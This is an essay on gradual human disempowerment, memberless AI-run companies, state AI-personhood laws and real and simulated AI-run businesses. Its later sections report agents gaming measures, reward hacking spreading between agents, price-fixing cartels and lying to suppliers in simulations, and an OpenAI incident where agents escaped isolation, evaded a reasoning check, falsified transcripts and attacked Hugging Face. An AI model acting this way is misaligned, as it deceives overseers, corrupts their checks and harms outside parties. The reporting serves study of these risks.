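In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one skeptic argued that the problem largely disappears if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its users intend. Shareholders who didn't want to become powerless, the skeptic reasoned, could ask an AI adviser about a reorganization that threatened their power and vote against it. Another reader expected AI-run companies to pass most of their profits to human shareholders, and asked how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Both found it easier to imagine a few people seizing power than everyone losing it.

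One of the paper's authors replied that owners already have little idea what their companies do. A defender of the paper described two competing teams of people and AI. The people in both teams tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, but those in the second insist on staying in charge. If only the stronger team survives, the first team wins and its people lose control.

The example depends heavily on that "if". Suppose the first team grows by 30 percent a year and the second by 25 percent, because people take time to check things. After ten years the first is about 14 times its original size and the second about 9 times. In a war that gap could be fatal. In ordinary business the second team would be a large and healthy company, and its owners might think control was worth the slower growth. Texas has accepted a less efficient electricity grid for much longer than ten years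 to keep control of it.

The takeovers of the 1980s also support the skeptics' view, because shareholders' votes still mattered after decades of disuse. However, the raiders relied on courts to enforce the sales and on managers to obey those courts. Legal rights depend on the institutions that enforce them, which is why Kulveit and colleagues worry about the state and the economy together.

AI agents might also be more obedient than employees, which would ease the principal-agent problem. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials who can think for themselves limit what a government can do. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, as perfectly obedient machines would not have, and the coup collapsed. Obedient AI would therefore reduce the risk that nobody is in control of an organization, but increase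 the danger from whoever is.

Companies will probably go on competing to serve customers, whoever does the work, but customers need money. Suppose people spend $100, of which $60 comes from wages and $40 from owning things. If the wages disappear, companies will compete just as hard for the owners' $40. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Everyone else would rely on government payments. AI might make many goods so cheap that modest payments would buy a lot, but people would need enough votes or influence to keep the payments coming.

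One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI representative that is loyal to them alone. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit doubts that this would be enough. Someone who sues a giant company today faces better lawyers, but the company can't think any better than the cleverest people it hires. With AI, it could outthink its opponent by buying far more computing power. Its agents could also share one strategy, whereas the representatives of a million people would have to reconcile all those people's wishes. Kulveit thinks people would still need a state that is committed to protecting them.

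This is a bet, as Kulveit says, because little is known about how AI systems of unequal ability bargain. Kulveit's group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

### A company without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an American company doesn't need owners, so there may be no owners to object. He first set out the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a business whose owners, called members, run it under an operating agreement, a contract that can say almost anything.

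Suppose Anna sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. She gives the company the program, a storage building and some money, then resigns. The program rents out the units and raises the rent whenever the building is more than 90 percent full. Nobody owns the company, but it can still own the building and sign contracts, and tenants can sue it. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern 2021) explains that this method works no matter how unintelligent the software is.

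Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule under the model law many states have copied. Critics replied that courts would find some way to block this, because his reading strays too far from legal experience or because judges would fear a robot takeover. He rejected these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). His case rests on the wording of the statutes, which is a good place to start, but judges sometimes refuse a literal reading that produces a result lawmakers plainly never intended.

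The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading and found it alarming. In a 2018 article he predicted that companies controlled solely by software would do best in crime and terrorism, since prison doesn't deter a program. He added that American governments mostly can't tell who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

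Anna's company would also leave its victims with little recourse. If the program does $1 million of damage by flooding a neighbor's warehouse and the company has only $200,000, the neighbor can collect only $200,000. When one company owns another, a court can sometimes make the parent pay. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*, this depends on things like whether the two kept their affairs properly separate. Anna's company would have no members, so the neighbor would have no parent company to sue for the rest.

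*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a different form, the A-corp, a human-owned company for AI agents. To the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, it answers that AI will become a bigger part of the economy anyway and that the returns have to go somewhere. With human owners, at least some of them would go to people. But human ownership doesn't ensure human control, because an owner could approve everything the agents propose, as the shareholders of Bethlehem Steel once approved their managers' choices.

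### The laws of 2026

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, name Idaho and Utah, and argue that philosophy and common sense require such laws. Tennessee's legislature passed another in April 2026, by 26 votes to 6 in one chamber and 93 to 2 in the other, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count similar bills in 12 states since 2022 and consider them premature, partly because some scholars think legal status could help hold advanced AI systems accountable.

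Most of these measures don't address Bayern's argument. In his scheme the company is the legal person, and the software only determines what the company does. According to AI Law Wiki, Tennessee's law excludes AI from the definition of a "natural person", but companies aren't natural persons either. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, comes closer because it would also bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors or managers, and a court could reasonably call Anna's program a manager.

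The Ohio bill would still have little effect on companies formed in other states, since American courts usually judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. Bayern says in Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that regulators would find it very hard to prevent autonomous companies, because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set one up. Few founders would accept the simpler remedy of each state requiring every LLC to name a living person who answers for its debts, because avoiding personal liability for those debts is a main reason for forming an LLC.

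Most of the debate over these bills doesn't help decide who should control a company. For example, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that when the sponsor of the Ohio bill was asked how he knew that AI would never have inner experience, he answered that humans bear God's image.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the gradual disempowerment argument more broadly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, protests and laws that would push the other way. He calls this technological determinism, citing Winner's *Autonomous Technology*. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which would make a worldwide and permanent loss of control less likely.

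Jedlička is right that people seldom accept such changes quietly, but his examples partly support the other side. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, but the studios still needed writers. If AI could have written the scripts well enough, the strike would have cost the studios much less.

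People can vote whether or not employers need them, so laws are better evidence for Jedlička's view than strikes are. On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed a law that forbids employers to rely solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Employers must also disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Unions campaigned for these rules and won them while companies were rapidly adopting AI.

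The word "solely" allows for very little human review. A manager who has to approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. She could read the reasons for a few and sign the rest, much like Ellul's manager. California's rule would do more if it also required her to have the time and information to disagree.

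## AI agents running shops and working in large teams

Seven weeks before California's governor signed that law, an AI agent managing a shop in San Francisco recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop is one of a few experiments that come close to an AI-run organization, in which AI agents make most operating decisions and do most of the work. Other agents have worked in groups of hundreds on programming and research problems. These cases help show which of the older claims about organizations depend on the members being people.

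### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, let Anthropic's model Claude run it as a business for about a month. They nicknamed the agent Claudius, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. It paid Andon Labs by the hour to restock the shop.

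Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send their money to an account that didn't exist. One night it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods.

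Claudius also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 percent discount, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. A shop that buys a snack for $8 and prices it at $10 makes $2, but with that discount it loses 50 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

Galbraith expected managers to protect their company's earnings so that nobody would interfere with how they ran it. Claudius gave away some of its stock even though its instructions mentioned bankruptcy. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too ready to agree to requests. If so, this was a principal-agent problem without a selfish agent, because Claudius failed its owners by trying to please whoever was talking to it.

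### What an AI manager changed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes a healthier business. Claudius now ran on newer Claude models, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The business was still tiny, though. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines across its network, with a little more than $14,000 in sales before costs.

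Anthropic had also given Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. Anthropic hoped this would end the careless discounts and gifts. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused.

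A $5 refund costs a shop as much as a $5 discount, so Cash had improved the figure people were worried about but moved part of the loss into refunds. Facebook did something similar when it measured meaningful conversation by counting comments. In both cases a measure of success had replaced the real goal. But a department head who moves costs out of a closely watched budget is usually protecting a bonus or a job. Cash had neither, and seems to have shared Claudius's tendency to say yes. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite having Cash as chief executive.

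Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash, the manager, had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, the shopkeeper. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. An employee stopped them when they were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a kind of deal that American law has banned since 1958. Galbraith argued that a superior can safely overrule specialists only with the help of another group that knows as much. Cash knew as much as Claudius, but this was little use when it made the same mistakes.

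Anthropic got better results from a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but Claudius could keep its promises. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters". Mumford complained that a bureaucracy originates nothing, but following a procedure helped Claudius because it had been improvising far too much.

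The business remained easy to trick. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try out a machine in their newsroom, and the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. The machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A shop and a café with human staff

By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs had moved on to businesses that employed people. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the shop's chief executive. Luna hired the staff, commissioned a mural and chose the stock, which includes candles, games and a book about the dangers of superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in these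 businesses has other agents below it handle purchasing, deliveries and messages to customers.

The worker Luna recommended dismissing had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training but did nothing more. Andon Labs finally asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. One of the company's founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

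By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and a visitor in September found no customers. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic had stronger models by then, so these results don't show the best an AI manager could do.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor tables and advertised for baristas. It was much worse at ordering supplies. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins among Mona's purchases. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that they would probably explode.

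Forgetfulness explains many of these mistakes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Mona forgot old orders and placed them again. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports ten orders to one supplier within 48 hours. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times. One emergency delivery arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off.

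Landymore blames needless supplies for using up more than three-quarters of the café's roughly $21,000 budget. This is probably unfair, since the ten duplicate orders wasted only $106 in delivery fees and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that much of the money went to one-time setup costs. By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales.

But the problem has persisted. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. If nine customers spend $6 each, the café takes in $54, and it may owe all of that for the AI before paying for coffee, rent or baristas.

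Many cafés run by people fail too, and there was no similar café with a human manager for comparison. The trials do show how much these businesses still depend on people. In the argument about gradual disempowerment, human staff matter because they can refuse to do something harmful, but at the café they mostly saved the business from accidents.

### Price-fixing in simulated businesses

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulations, where they have been much less friendly. In its Vending-Bench test, an agent runs a simulated vending business with instructions to end up with as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several earlier Claude models had deceived others and sought power over them to pursue that goal. The company found no such behavior in Claude Opus 4.8, apart from some price-fixing, but this model also earned less.

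The behavior came back in the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But models did not always keep their agreements. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

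The claim about measures fits this case well. Most owners want to make money without breaking the law, but the simulation records only the money. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies also resembles what Galbraith and Winner expected of large companies. Galbraith explained such plans by managers' wish for security, which can't be the reason here. The agent may have inferred that control would help it earn more, or it may have been imitating the many ruthless businesspeople in its training data.

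Agents were very lenient in real shops and very tough in simulated ones. They were mostly different models, and nobody in the simulation was pressing them for a discount. An agent's behavior seems to depend a good deal on what it has to maximize and who is talking to it.

### Counting the tasks that agents complete

A figure can also be accurate and still mislead people about how much agents can do alone. If a laboratory's agents complete half of their research tasks without help, the laboratory is still far from being run by AI. A project might consist of five such tasks, each of which depends on the one before. An agent with an even chance of completing each task would finish the whole project alone only once in 32 attempts on average. A researcher would have to step in the rest of the time.

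The laboratory's rate can also change while the agents stay the same. Suppose they complete 80 percent of monitoring tasks, such as watching over a long experiment, but only 20 percent of coding tasks. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the agents complete 50 percent overall. If the researchers learn what the agents are good at and make four-fifths of the tasks monitoring, the rate rises to 68 percent. The rate can also fall as agents improve, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant who is improving. The researchers might know why the rate had changed, but a manager who saw only the overall rate would not.

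### How cheating spreads

A coding agent can pass an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments to find out whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. He fixed the design of each experiment in advance and used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played.

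Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a program might be meant to double numbers, but one test might require it to turn 3 into 7. An honest agent can submit code that returns 6 and fails the test, or it can report the faulty test. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 7 whenever the input is 3, which the instructions forbade.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labeled code that passed the tests as accepted, even when it had passed by cheating. These are the results for the model that Vaid used most:

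| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. In many of the experiments, Vaid changed only a line or a label in the record, so the large differences are hard to attribute to anything else.

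The results resemble a familiar pattern in which a group teaches its members what they can get away with. Vaid compares them with research on people, who are more likely to break a rule after seeing someone else break it with approval. Approval mattered even for agents working alone. When Vaid told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that had an empty record and wasn't told this.

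But much of the effect may not be social. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, but 72 of 84 still copied it when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt, so those 72 weren't giving in to a group. Every honest solution failed, so the cheat also showed agents how to pass, and this may have tempted them as much as a teammate's example did.

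Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbors without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Over the whole experiment, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

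Cheating can grow quickly in such a network because a small share of cheaters can be neighbors to a much larger share of agents. If 11 percent of agents cheat and are scattered at random, about half of all agents have at least one cheater among their six neighbors. If 30 percent cheat, almost nine in ten agents have at least one.

Warnings slowed the spread of cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when a single teammate had, but only 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Similarly, people who object to a bad practice at work often have less effect after management has approved it.

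Agents lose bad habits more easily than people do, though. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, while agents that started with an empty record did so 32 percent of the time. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 percent of the time, hardly different from 32. A company can't replace its staff every evening with people who have the same skills and no memory of the day. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

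How often agents copy a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid adds that other researchers found an older Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the test. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents which are safe individually often don't make a safe group. Vaid's main model is an example, since it rarely cheated when it worked alone.

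Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems and shared a library of successful solutions. One agent discovered a flaw in the grading, and its method spread through the library. Some agents were reluctant to use it at first but gave in because others were getting ahead, much as Ellul would have predicted. The agents had legitimately solved 37 problems before this, and tbreak reports that they used the flaw to pass the other 34 in 27 minutes.

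About 24 percent of the agents objected. They checked the false proofs, warned others and, unlike Wiener's machines of flesh and blood, sent objections up to the people in charge. But DeepMind wasn't actively watching the channel it had provided for complaints, and the agents had no power to stop the cheating.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest case happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

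Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Much of the agents' collective effort went into fooling the scoring. The agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had reached their answers, and they worked hard to get around that check. This is the clearest example so far of agents that pursue a measure of success at the expense of the task.

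Within days the agents had something like a management structure. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. In a sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that came directly or indirectly from that agent. The agents also adopted shared words for claiming or halting a job.

Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Galbraith's specialists cooperate partly because a growing company promotes them, but these agents could not be promoted. He also thought that people can come to prefer a group's goals to their own, which is closer to what happened here. Cooperation was probably easier for the agents than it is for people, since many of them had the same problem and some had identical tasks.

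The investigators had evidence that nobody has about a human organization. They could read more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Berle and Means, by contrast, had to guess who controlled many of their 200 companies. But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators checked. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents that were often unreliable. They were better placed than General Electric's president was with his engineers, but like him they had to trust work they couldn't fully check.

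OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators free use of its models. The investigators acknowledge that they wanted other companies to invite outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Who answers for the agents

Winner feared that large organizations spread blame so widely that it falls on no one. AI agents can make excuses that shift blame in this way. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. When another employee said it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that this "would need CEO approval anyway". The chief executive was another copy of the same model. Claudius had no job to protect, so it was probably repeating what people say in that position.

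The excuses don't work as well for the companies that run the agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined a project that other agents had begun, and none of them planned all of it. But OpenAI had started every agent and set its task, and California sued OpenAI. At the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so a worker with a complaint knows whom to approach. Neither company had junior employees in between whom it could blame. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to fifty companies, responsibility would have been much harder to assign.

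An owner can also shut agents down in a way that no employer can shut down a staff. But the owner has to notice the trouble first, and Anthropic warned in August 2026 that today's institutions assume people can supervise at human speed. OpenAI's agents set up their main message board on the evening of July 8 and began the attack on July 11.
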